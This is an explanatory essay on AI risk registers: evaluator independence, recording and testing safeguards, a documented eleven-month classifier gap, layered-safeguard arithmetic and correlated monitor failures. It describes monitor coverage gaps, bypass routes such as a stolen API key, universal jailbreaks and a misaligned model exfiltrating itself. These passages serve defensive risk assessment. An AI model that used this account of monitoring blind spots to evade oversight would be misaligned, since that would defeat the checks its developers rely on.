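Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much evidence as possible. She says this would let companies learn from one another, let outside scientists form their own views, and let people judge the evaluators' work, since a verdict alone doesn't show whether the investigation was any good. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

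### Do outsiders know enough?

Developers can reasonably object that relying on outside test scores would lead them to underestimate their models. Their staff have worked with a model for months and know which prompts and tools suit it, so an outsider with one week will often get lower scores.

The highest score for an ability sets the lower bound on what a model can do, so nobody has to rely on an outside evaluator's score if the developer's own is higher. A low outside score can mislead, however, when a developer presents it as confirmation of its own low score. An evaluator who knew the model poorly would have scored low whether or not the model had the ability, so the agreement is weak evidence.

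Familiarity with a model also has drawbacks, because the people who built it may share the assumptions behind its tests, while outsiders bring other methods. Preparing material for outsiders can help too. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which contained the fourth incident.

Companies can also narrow the gap by sharing more with evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, to help evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does. The team has six people, and Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

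That access may make the evaluators themselves less independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges adds that METR's staff would fail the conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The companies METR assesses also give it access to models and let it use them for free.

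METR acknowledges that these relationships affect its work. In the four-company assessment, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Most of these effects would matter less if other evaluators, with different funders and social ties, could examine the same evidence.

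## Recording a safeguard that serves several risks

Safeguards can share a flaw, just as tests can. In the invented register, refusal training and account monitoring each appear under all three entries, and the classifier appears under A and B, so three safeguards are mentioned eight times. If each entry describes the classifier separately, someone who changes it has to correct both descriptions and may well miss one. Someone skimming the register could also mistake the eight mentions for eight safeguards.

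A better arrangement is to keep the safeguards in their own list, where each is described once, and link that list to the risk entries with a table. Each cell in the table pairs one safeguard with one risk and holds the evidence that the safeguard works against that risk.

Suppose the developer has now tried its classifier on 200 requests for help with biological agents, and the classifier blocked 190 of them. The table would look like this:

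| Safeguard | A: break-ins | B: biological agent | C: manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No test | No test | No test |
| Account monitoring | No test | No test | No test |
| Classifier | No test | Blocked 190 of 200 requests | Not built for this |

Only one of the eight mentions is supported by a test. Each column shows which safeguards a risk entry relies on, and each row shows which entries would be affected if that safeguard failed.

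Real tables would be much bigger. Singapore's register for AI agents has 46 risks and 88 controls, which makes 4,048 possible pairs. Most would be empty, but if each control helped with three risks on average, 264 links would still need evidence. GovTech arranges the register by risk, so a user opens a risk to see the recommended controls. That suits someone designing a system, but a developer that finds a broken control needs to start from the control and look up the risks it helps with.

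*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri and colleagues, 2025), a review from MIT, collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents and found that the documents used terms such as "red teaming" for different actions by different people. A name is therefore not enough to identify a safeguard, even inside one company, where "monitoring" could mean a program that reads every message or an analyst who looks at a few accounts a week.

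The same safeguard may also have to stop very different opponents. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes how its protections for model weights make it harder for a weapon-maker to steal a model and strip out its safeguards, and harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the company. According to a security blogger's commentary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections aim to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Leaving out sophisticated insiders probably matters more for the second threat, because a misaligned model would already be working inside the company's systems.

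### What to record about each safeguard

The classifier's record might look like this. A route is any way of reaching the model, and the API is the interface customers' software uses to call the model.

| Field | Classifier |
|---|---|
| Should stop | Requests for help with biological agents or with breaking into networks |
| Versions | Classifier version 3, on the model awaiting release |
| Routes | Website and app; API |
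| Tests for each risk | Entry B: blocked 190 of 200 requests on 8 September 2026. Entry A: none |
| Known limits | Reads one conversation at a time; all test requests were in English |
| Owner | Head of misuse safeguards |

The record needs the classifier's version as well as the model's, because developers change classifiers often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to block fewer harmless biology questions. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally reacted to harmful ones, but the old version's block rate no longer describes the classifier in use. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had changed its classifiers repeatedly, partly to cut costs. Before a significant change, it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty, paying outsiders to find ways past the new version.

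A safeguard's known limits should include how much traffic it covers, because recording only "monitoring: yes" can hide large differences in coverage. According to rud.is, one monitor of Anthropic staff's AI use reads 25% of the potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use. If sampling is random, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of a model's ten harmful actions is 94% in the first group and 2% in the second.

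A second program then filters out false alarms before staff review the rest. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that this filter cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases discarded most of the real alarms. Someone who knew only that a monitor existed would badly overestimate the chance of it catching a real problem.

The safeguard's owner is responsible for more than the owner of a single link. Other teams will want exceptions, for example for a customer that does vaccine research or an engineer testing a new product, and the owner needs to hear about each one. Otherwise, the record will describe the safeguard as it was designed rather than as other teams run it.

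### How to test a safeguard

Under Appendix 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories consider how far their mitigations work as planned, how far people could get around them or switch them off, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A red-teaming exercise mainly tests whether people can get around a safeguard. It provides little evidence about whether the safeguard is running everywhere it should be, because the red team usually attacks a version set up properly for the test.

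The Code asks for more testing of the safeguards that a risk judgement depends on. The evidence about the model's ability is weak for entry B, so the judgement there depends on the classifier, which needs thorough testing for that risk. Appendix 3.3 doesn't set a pass mark or require a separate table of results for each risk. But signatories judge each systemic risk separately, so a developer that tested its classifier on only one risk would struggle to justify relying on it for the others.

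The UK AI Security Institute sets out a fuller process in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025):

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including the risk, the people who might cause it and any assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards that should achieve this.
3. Collect and document evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
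5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The Institute also separates safeguards that act on the model's answers, safeguards that control who gets access, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others working. A bug bounty is a maintenance safeguard. In the register, it belongs in the classifier's record rather than in its own column under entry B, because it protects people only if the developer fixes what the bounty hunters find.

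These principles are guidance and cover only misuse by people, so a developer would have to adapt them for safeguards against a model's own behaviour. They are most useful for a register because they start testing from a requirement about a particular harm and a particular kind of attacker. A classifier that serves two entries therefore has two requirements to meet.

### Why a test on entry B earns no credit for entry A

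For entry B, the classifier has to stop a person with basic science training from getting sustained help over a long project. For entry A, it has to stop a low-skilled attacker from getting help with a break-in, and one working answer might be enough.

Suppose each request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, as the test on entry B suggests. The attacker in entry A, who needs one answer, would get it after about 20 requests on average. Someone who needed 30 answers for entry B would have to send about 600, giving account monitoring far more opportunities to detect them. A 95% block rate therefore provides much less protection for entry A, even if the classifier achieves it there.

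(The requests would not be independent if someone found a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question in a field. That person could get all 30 answers with 30 requests. This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks in biology, where it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.)

The block rate for entry A is likely to be lower. Security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a classifier that blocked every question about exploiting a flaw would be useless to paying customers. The developer would probably set it to let more through. Attackers may also have the model work as an agent, in which case the classifier sees commands and error messages, whereas the 200 test requests were all written questions about biology.

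Anthropic has found that one safeguard can perform differently in different fields. The company paraphrases the text Claude writes between tool uses to make it harder for other companies to train their models on Claude's output. It tested this safeguard by training models on real transcripts and measuring how much they improved. rud.is reports that the paraphrasing clearly reduced the gains on coding and cyber tests, but that results in biology were mixed. A developer that tested only cyber would have missed the biology results.

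Even very thorough testing applies only to the risk it covers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The company concluded that it had met its goal of having the internal system find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants together. This is impressive evidence for an entry like B, since the bounty had averaged more than 100 active hackers a month in the year before, but none of it concerns break-ins.

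The developer could start filling the gap in entry A by testing the classifier on 200 requests for help with intrusion, including some that arrive partway through an agent's work. The test should also include legitimate security questions and count how many the classifier blocks by mistake. Otherwise, a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

### Eleven months without the classifier

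A classifier also gives no protection on traffic it does not screen, however high its block rate. Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the company's models and judge their answers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what Anthropic disclosed in its August report. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It said such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor before April 2026, for example as a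 red-teamer.

The cause was a single setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifier would have flagged, so reviewers received no alarms. Anyone who later wanted to find a dangerous conversation had to go back to the raw transcripts.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described checking that its classifiers worked consistently by sending identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own systems. It reported that all three blocked the same content. But this kind of check covers only the access routes it includes, and Anthropic later acknowledged that the report had not considered the human-feedback platforms.

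The same report listed who could use models without the classifiers. A life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and government staff with security clearances could use a separate version. The list omitted the contractors, who numbered about 50,000.

Anthropic had also said in February that if its classifiers were down and harmful requests got answers, it would consider this somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak was available, but worse. It expected such periods to be rare. When it wrote this, the classifiers had been off on the contractors' platforms for about nine months.

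### What the review found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent through the platforms in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

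The review is good evidence that nobody openly and repeatedly asked for help with a weapon, but weaker evidence that no careful person spread harmless-looking questions over many conversations. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so short conversations don't rule out sustained use by one person. Anthropic makes a similar point in the August report when it explains why it wants to keep customers' data for 30 days. As rud.is summarises it, the individual requests in a weapons project can look harmless until someone reads them together.

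thezvi also doubts that short conversations are safe. An attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, and a single good answer could then help a lot. In February, Anthropic had admitted to some uncertainty on this point, though it still thought that sustained help was much more useful to an attacker.

Anthropic revised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It did this without finding any harm, which makes sense because the rating had depended partly on protections that were missing for 50,000 people. (Its rating for misaligned models also rose from "very low" to "low" in August, but that was because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

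Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would consider a clever jailbreak and would also suspect that they had found a route that bypassed the classifiers completely.

A second incident in April 2026 involved such a route. After an outside tip, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models, including Mythos Preview, for unassigned work. They could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and The Next Web reports that nobody took model weights or customer data.

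In mid-August, The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers could have no such gaps, or they may not have looked, or they may have looked and not published what they found. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to encourage others to check. Until some do, nobody can tell whether an eleven-month gap is unusual.

### Naming the routes

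The link between a safeguard and a risk has to name the routes the safeguard covers. The description "Blocks requests for help with biological agents" would have been true of Anthropic's classifier on its public products throughout the eleven months, but a reader would reasonably have assumed it was true everywhere.

In the invented register, the developer could add a table of routes to the classifier's record:

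| Route | Blocks? | Logs alarms? | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website and app | Yes | Yes | 8 September 2026 |
| API | Yes | Yes | 8 September 2026 |
| API for approved researchers | No, by agreement | Yes | 8 September 2026 |
| Contractors' rating tool | Unknown | Unknown | Never |
| Outside evaluators | No, on purpose | Yes | 8 September 2026 |

Blocking and logging need separate columns because either can fail alone. If blocking fails but logging works, staff can find the dangerous conversations and close the accounts. If both fail, the log shows no alarms, just as it would if nobody were misusing that route.

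The developer can tell these cases apart by sending every route a test message that should always set off the classifier, then checking for both the block and the log entry. Anthropic's platforms also had a natural version of this test, because some contractors' job was to try to get dangerous answers, so a working classifier should have raised alarms regularly. If anyone had counted alarms for each route, a total of zero would have looked wrong.

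Test messages can't reveal a route that nobody has listed. To find such routes, the developer can compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifier screened. If the model answered 10 million requests in a day, according to the developer's computing records, and the classifier screened 9.6 million, then 400,000 went around it. Some of these will be approved exceptions, and the developer can look for the source of the rest. The count of answers must come from a system that the classifier's settings can't affect. Otherwise, one wrong setting could hide the same traffic from both counts.

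The outside evaluators' route needs a different safeguard because the developer has switched the classifier off there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in its cyber incidents were running without cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their abilities. The test environment therefore has to contain the model, so the register should name it as the safeguard for this route and record who checked that it was sealed.

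A detailed list of unprotected routes would help attackers, so developers have a good reason not to publish it. Anthropic left some weaknesses of its internal monitoring, including simple ways to disable it, out of the public version of its August report. Developers can restrict who reads the list, but the people who rate the risk still need to see it. The public version could give the share of traffic that each safeguard covers and say that some routes are unprotected.

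For entry B, the developer should change the classifier's cell to "Blocked 190 of 200 requests on the website and API; contractors' tool not checked". The developer should check the contractors' tool before crediting the classifier with any protection there or considering how much the classifier adds to the other safeguards.

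## Crediting layered safeguards without counting the same protection twice

Entry A lists three safeguards against break-ins, none of which the developer had tested for that risk. Suppose it now tests each one separately on the same 200 requests for help with an intrusion. Refusal training stops 90% of them, the classifier 95% and account monitoring 80%. The developer could multiply the three failure rates (10% × 5% × 20%) and record that 1 request in 1,000 gets through all three.

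The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Safety engineers call the stacking of imperfect safeguards "defence in depth". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which prevents every infection but which together reduce the risk substantially. The reduction is smaller if the people who skip the vaccine also skip the mask, because both measures then leave the same people unprotected. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers for generative AI, but nobody works out how much protection each layer adds. Chemical engineers have had rules for working this out since the 1990s.

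### Layers of protection analysis

Layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, is a quick way to estimate how often an accident would happen despite a plant's safeguards. Several chemical companies developed versions of it, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the first textbook in 2001. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, think analysts have probably done several million of these studies. Bridges and Dowell are two of the method's originators.

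As AIChE describes it, the analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its first failure happens, and multiplies that by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed:

$$f = f_0 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose a tank's pressure controller fails once every ten years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to act one time in ten, and a relief valve fails to open one time in 100. The tank would rupture about once every 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01). If the company finds that too often, it adds a layer. The estimate is accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

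According to Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it is effective against the scenario, independent and auditable. A safeguard may pass these tests for one scenario but not another. For entry A, monitoring is effective only if the developer closes the account before the attacker can use the answer, so an alert that staff read the next morning may earn no credit.

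A layer is independent if it does not depend on the first failure or on any part of another layer. Bridges and colleagues describe companies that wire two sensors and two valves through one controller and count them as two separate systems. This lowers the calculated failure probability, but both systems fail if the controller fails, so the equipment should count as one layer. Likewise, an analyst can credit a shift of operators only once in a scenario, even if two different operators would respond.

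A layer also includes everything that could disable it. In several companies' studies, relief valves themselves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but workers had left a nearby isolation valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a seal meant to keep it open. The committee behind a later LOPA textbook therefore told sites with such valves to assume a 10% failure rate until they could prove a lower one. An AI classifier's settings are likewise part of its layer, as Anthropic found when one setting disabled both blocking and logging.

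Some layers are only partly independent. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) mentions layers that have separate equipment but share compressed air, electricity or cooling water. According to *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, treating such layers as independent overstates the protection, and ignoring one of them understates it. Bridges and colleagues say that analysts cannot use LOPA here and need a method such as an event tree. In an event tree, analysts follow the scenario one layer at a time and estimate how likely each layer is to fail, given that the earlier ones have failed.

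### Working out entry A

The developer can do this for entry A by counting requests. Refusal training let 20 of the 200 through. The result then depends on how many of those 20 the other two safeguards also miss:

| How the safeguards fail | Past refusal training | Also past the classifier | Also past monitoring | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The classifier misses half of what gets past refusal training | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
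| The same, and monitoring relies on the classifier's flags | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 20 |

In every row, the classifier stops 95% of the 200 requests and misses ten. The rows differ in how many of those ten the model answers. When the classifier misses half of what gets past refusal training, all ten are among the 20 requests that the model answers. Refusal training then adds no protection beyond the classifier, because the classifier would have blocked every request that the model refused.

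If monitoring staff look only at accounts that the classifier has flagged, nobody looks at the ten requests it missed. The three safeguards together then fail 1 time in 20, the same rate as the classifier alone. The classifier and monitoring would count as a single layer in LOPA. On a route where someone has switched the classifier off, monitoring would have no flags to work from, and 1 request in 10 would get through.

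A developer can still multiply miss rates if it measures each safeguard only on the requests that the earlier ones let through. In the bottom row, refusal training lets through 10% of requests, the classifier misses 50% of those, and monitoring misses all the rest, so 5% get past all three. It is a mistake to multiply rates measured separately on all 200 requests.

The developer may not need a new test to measure how much refusal training and the classifier overlap. It can count how many of the 20 requests that the model answered also got past the classifier. It should expect about one if the two safeguards fail independently. Ten would be overwhelming evidence of overlap, but two or more would get past about a quarter of the time even without overlap. To check monitoring as well, the developer has to run requests through the whole system. If none of 200 got through, the true failure rate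 would probably be below 1.5%, which excludes 1 in 20 but not 1 in 100. It would take about 3,000 requests without a failure to support the figure of 1 in 1,000.

### The beta factor

Plant engineers usually can't count overlaps like this, because good equipment rarely fails, and two pieces rarely fail together. They often estimate the overlap with a beta factor instead. They split a component's failure rate, *λ*, into failures that affect it alone and common-cause failures, which disable the whole group at once. Beta is the common-cause share:

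$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{independent}} + \lambda_{\text{common}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_{\text{common}}}{\lambda}$$

Suppose two identical sensors each fail 1% of the time. If they failed independently, both would fail 1 time in 10,000. If instead 10% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause that disables both (a beta of 10%), that cause alone disables both 1 time in 1,000, and both fail about 1 time in 900 overall. A third identical sensor with the same shared cause improves this only to about 1 in 1,000, just as extra tests with the same flaw add little evidence.

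Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, says that looking for the factors that tie failures together means looking for similarities, such as shared design, software, staff, procedures or location. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions for choosing a beta. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives typical betas of 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. A scoring method by Humphreys, which *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies to nuclear plants' digital controls, gives a beta of 30% if every feature gets the worst score.

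These values are too low to account for the overlap in entry A's table. If 10% of the classifier's misses shared a cause with failures of refusal training, about 1 request in 540 would get through all three safeguards. At 30%, it would be about 1 in 280. The figure of 1 in 100 requires all of the classifier's misses to be shared. A developer that used a beta from industrial equipment could therefore still overestimate its AI safeguards.

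The simple model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component or none. In Entry A, one possible cause could disable both refusal training and the classifier, and another could disable both the classifier and monitoring. The nuclear study handles such cases by letting a component belong to several groups, each with its own beta. A developer could do the same in its register. Even without beta values, the list of groups would show which safeguards are likely to fail together.

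### Why AI safeguards fail together

The classifier that screens requests is often a retrained language model, and some monitors read the protected model's internal signals. Safeguards built this way can fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested an open model and seven monitors on 647 harmful requests. Each monitor's catch rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high on requests the model refused as on those it answered. The monitors caught between 4% and 55% of the largest group of answered requests, which had 340. A classifier that misses half of what gets past refusal training would therefore be close to the best monitor in the study.

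Combining monitors did not help much. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than independent failures would predict. On a group of 344 requests that the model answered, the best single monitor missed 153, while all seven together missed 184 when Karne limited them to as many false alarms as one monitor. Karne traces the overlap to the model and the monitors using the same cues to recognise harm. Retraining one monitor on more varied examples raised its catch rate on answered requests from 24% to 89%, so developers can reduce the overlap. The study used single questions in English and publicly available monitors, and a company's specialised classifier may do better.

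The size of the effect follows from a formula for two layers that see the same request, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = ab + \rho\, s_a s_b, \qquad s_a = \sqrt{a(1-a)}, \quad s_b = \sqrt{b(1-b)}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two failure rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between failures, which is 0 if they are independent. The terms *s* measure how much each layer's results vary between requests. For refusal training and the classifier, the combined failure rate is 0.5% if the correlation is 0. Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles it, to about 1.2%.

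Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two open models. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates underestimated the assembled system's failure rate in every comparison precise enough to tell. The same method predicted that the system would reject 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it rejected 83%. Multiplying separate rates can therefore understate how often layered safeguards reject harmless requests, as well as the risk that remains.

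The cause of the overlap is uncertain. No pair of safeguards failed together clearly more often than two runs of the same test did on a model without safeguards. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. If that is typical, replacing a classifier with one of a different design might not reduce the overlap much. But both models date from 2023, and newer ones could behave differently.

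Developers also use language models as judges, for example to review conversations that a classifier has flagged. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. By the standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), even a thousand judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

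Buying a judge or classifier from another company may reduce shared errors only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or basic architecture, and also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more alike as capability rises. Hossain and colleagues found especially strong dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers.

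A safeguard's code can have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program. The versions had substantial common-mode failure, meaning that separately written programs failed in the same way. If related models write, review and test a safeguard, they may all overlook the same flaw.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the argument to techniques for training models to behave safely. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail 1 time in 10 billion if they were independent, and 1 time in 10 if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that pretends to share its developer's aims. Five of the conditions could defeat training on human ratings,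 a standard way to teach refusals, and the same five could defeat two other cheap techniques. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses tended to be costly. Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it suggests that the easiest layers for developers to add will share weaknesses.

A developer that wants a more independent layer could choose one that does not depend on a language model's judgement. Shah and colleagues include access restrictions among their layers, such as offering a model with dangerous capabilities only to vetted users. Vetting can fail, but usually for different reasons than a classifier. Shah and colleagues also recommend having different people build and attack the safeguards, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

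### Results before and after safeguards

The 200 requests show how often the safeguards stop someone, but not how much harm the model could do when they fail. For that, the developer needs the result from the helpful-only model, which solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report both kinds of result, because either can mislead alone.

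They describe four combinations:

| | Released model reliably refuses | Released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found before safeguards** | Probably low risk, even if someone removes the safeguards | Perhaps acceptable now, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found before safeguards** | Perhaps acceptable through a controlled service, but not as a download | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

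A developer with only the result after safeguards cannot tell the two rows of the table apart, and the difference matters if someone steals or retrains the model. With only the result before safeguards, the developer cannot tell the columns apart, so it does not know whether its protections work.

Both results belong in entry A, with the 200 requests under step 1 and the 40 tasks under steps 2 and 3. The developer should also give the 40 tasks to the released version, with the same tools and number of attempts. If that version solved none, the developer could attribute the difference to the safeguards, because the underlying model could solve 12.

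The difference would still not measure how strong the safeguards are. The 12 successes are a lower bound on what the model can do. Bowen and colleagues point out that a result with safeguards in place is also only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, since nobody can test every way around the safeguards. Subtracting one lower bound from another does not give a bound, so the register should show both results, not just the difference.

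In early 2025, companies rarely published evaluation results for their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, while Anthropic had concentrated on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that refused less. OpenAI compared results with and without safeguards in its report on o1. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they could not get versions without them. The EU's Code of Practice has since made the comparison part of a Model Report.

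### Can anyone know these probabilities?

A critic could say that these numbers mean little when the opponent is a person. Unlike excess pressure in a tank, an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard, and other people can copy a method that works. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a safeguard's strength depends on who is attacking it. The classifier's 5% figure describes 200 particular requests, and an attacker would choose different ones.

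The objection is correct about what the figures cover. The worst result in entry A's table, 1 in 20, is the worst that is consistent with the separate rates on those 200 requests. It is not an upper limit on the risk, because an attacker who has found a reliable way past the classifier could succeed much more often. The developer should estimate that case separately, giving no credit to the classifier or to any monitoring that relies on it.

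False precision is a problem in chemical plants too. Bridges and colleagues complain that analysts take failure rates from handbooks without checking their own equipment, and sometimes add extra factors until the result meets the company's target. Some companies now require LOPA for every scenario, although Bridges and colleagues expected analysts to use it on perhaps 1% to 5% and experienced teams to judge the rest. An AI developer could likewise do the arithmetic only for entries where the decision depends on how much the safeguards add.

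Leaving out the numbers does not remove the assumption, though, because someone who reads a list of three safeguards will probably assume that each one adds protection. Stelling and colleagues found a company framework that made the assumption explicit, claiming without evidence that "if one layer is compromised, others remain effective". Writing down the dependencies gives reviewers something to check and can show the developer what to fix. For instance, if monitoring relies on the classifier's flags, the developer could have staff review a random sample of unflagged accounts.

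A range is more honest than a single figure, and it narrows as the developer learns more. Before anyone counts the overlaps, entry A's range runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. If the developer confirms that monitoring works only from the classifier's flags, the best case becomes 1 in 200, because the developer can then credit only refusal training and the classifier. The entry could then read: "On 200 test requests, we estimate that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 would get through. Monitoring depends on the classifier. We have not yet counted how many requests were both answered by the model and missed by the classifier, and we have no estimate for attackers who adapt to our safeguards."

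## Finding risk entries with no evaluation behind them

Entries A and B now have several evaluation results, even if some are weak. Entry C, on large-scale manipulation, has none. That gap is easy to see in a register of three entries, but a developer with a hundred entries and several hundred tests needs a coverage analysis, which compares the list of risks with the available tests to find risks that no test addresses.

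### Mapping tests to steps

The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the list of risks before looking at the tests. People who start from the tests tend to list the risks they can already measure.
2. List the tests, with the model version and date of each. Include private tests and those run by outside evaluators.
3. Map each test to the steps of a scenario that it informs.
4. Mark the steps that no test informs.
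5. Ask a second person to repeat the mapping without seeing the first person's answers.

The developer has already broken entry A into four steps. If it does the same for B and C, the map looks like this:

| Entry | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1. The attacker gets the model to help | 200 requests for help with an intrusion |
| A | 2. The attacker finds a weakness | 12 of 40 tasks solved |
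| A | 3. The attacker uses it to get in | The same 40 tasks |
| A | 4. The attacker moves through the network | None |
| B | 1. The person gets the model to help | Classifier blocked 190 of 200 requests |
| B | 2. The model's help is correct | 0 of 60 attempts at the proxy task |
| B | 3. The person carries out the laboratory work | A trial with other companies' 2025 models |
| C | 1. Someone gets the model to help | None |
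| C | 2. The model tailors messages to each person | None |
| C | 3. The messages reach large numbers of people | None |
| C | 4. The messages change what people believe or do | None |

Five of the 11 steps have no evaluation behind them. Four are in entry C and one is in entry A. Mapping evaluations to whole entries would have hidden the gap in A, because A already has tests. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks could help fill that gap.

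*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) also links tests to risks in two steps. It maps 19 public benchmarks to specific harms, and then maps those harms to the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, because the legal categories are broad and most benchmarks measure one narrow behaviour.

### Which risks go on the list

Checking a register for empty cells won't find risks that were never listed. The invented register covers three of the Code's four required risks but omits loss of control, so a signatory would have to add an entry for it. That entry would probably start out as empty as entry C.

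Real frameworks have similar omissions. Of the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues reviewed, nine monitored between two and four kinds of risk. Only Google DeepMind covered all four that the reviewers had suggested, which closely match the Code's. Few companies explained what they had left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for documenting their reasons. (The reviewers work for SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework.)

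Cohere, a Canadian developer, says it leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and models that copy themselves because studies of how likely these are to cause harm are methodologically immature and often lack clear threat models. That is a fair reason not to set a threshold, since a company can't sensibly commit to a test that doesn't work. But it is a poor reason to leave out the risks, because immature studies don't show whether they are large or small. Cohere could keep such risks on its list and record that it knows of no good test for them.

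OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, and Stelling and colleagues mention measurability as one of them. A developer that applied this criterion strictly would never have an entry with no evaluation behind it, even if its models posed many untested risks.

None of the 12 companies committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. The review covers only published commitments, so a company may track more risks than its framework mentions. The review also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

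### Checking the map with a second person

People can reasonably disagree about whether a test informs a step. For example, one person might think a multiple-choice exam about persuasion techniques is relevant to step 4 of entry C, while another might think it shows only what the model has read.

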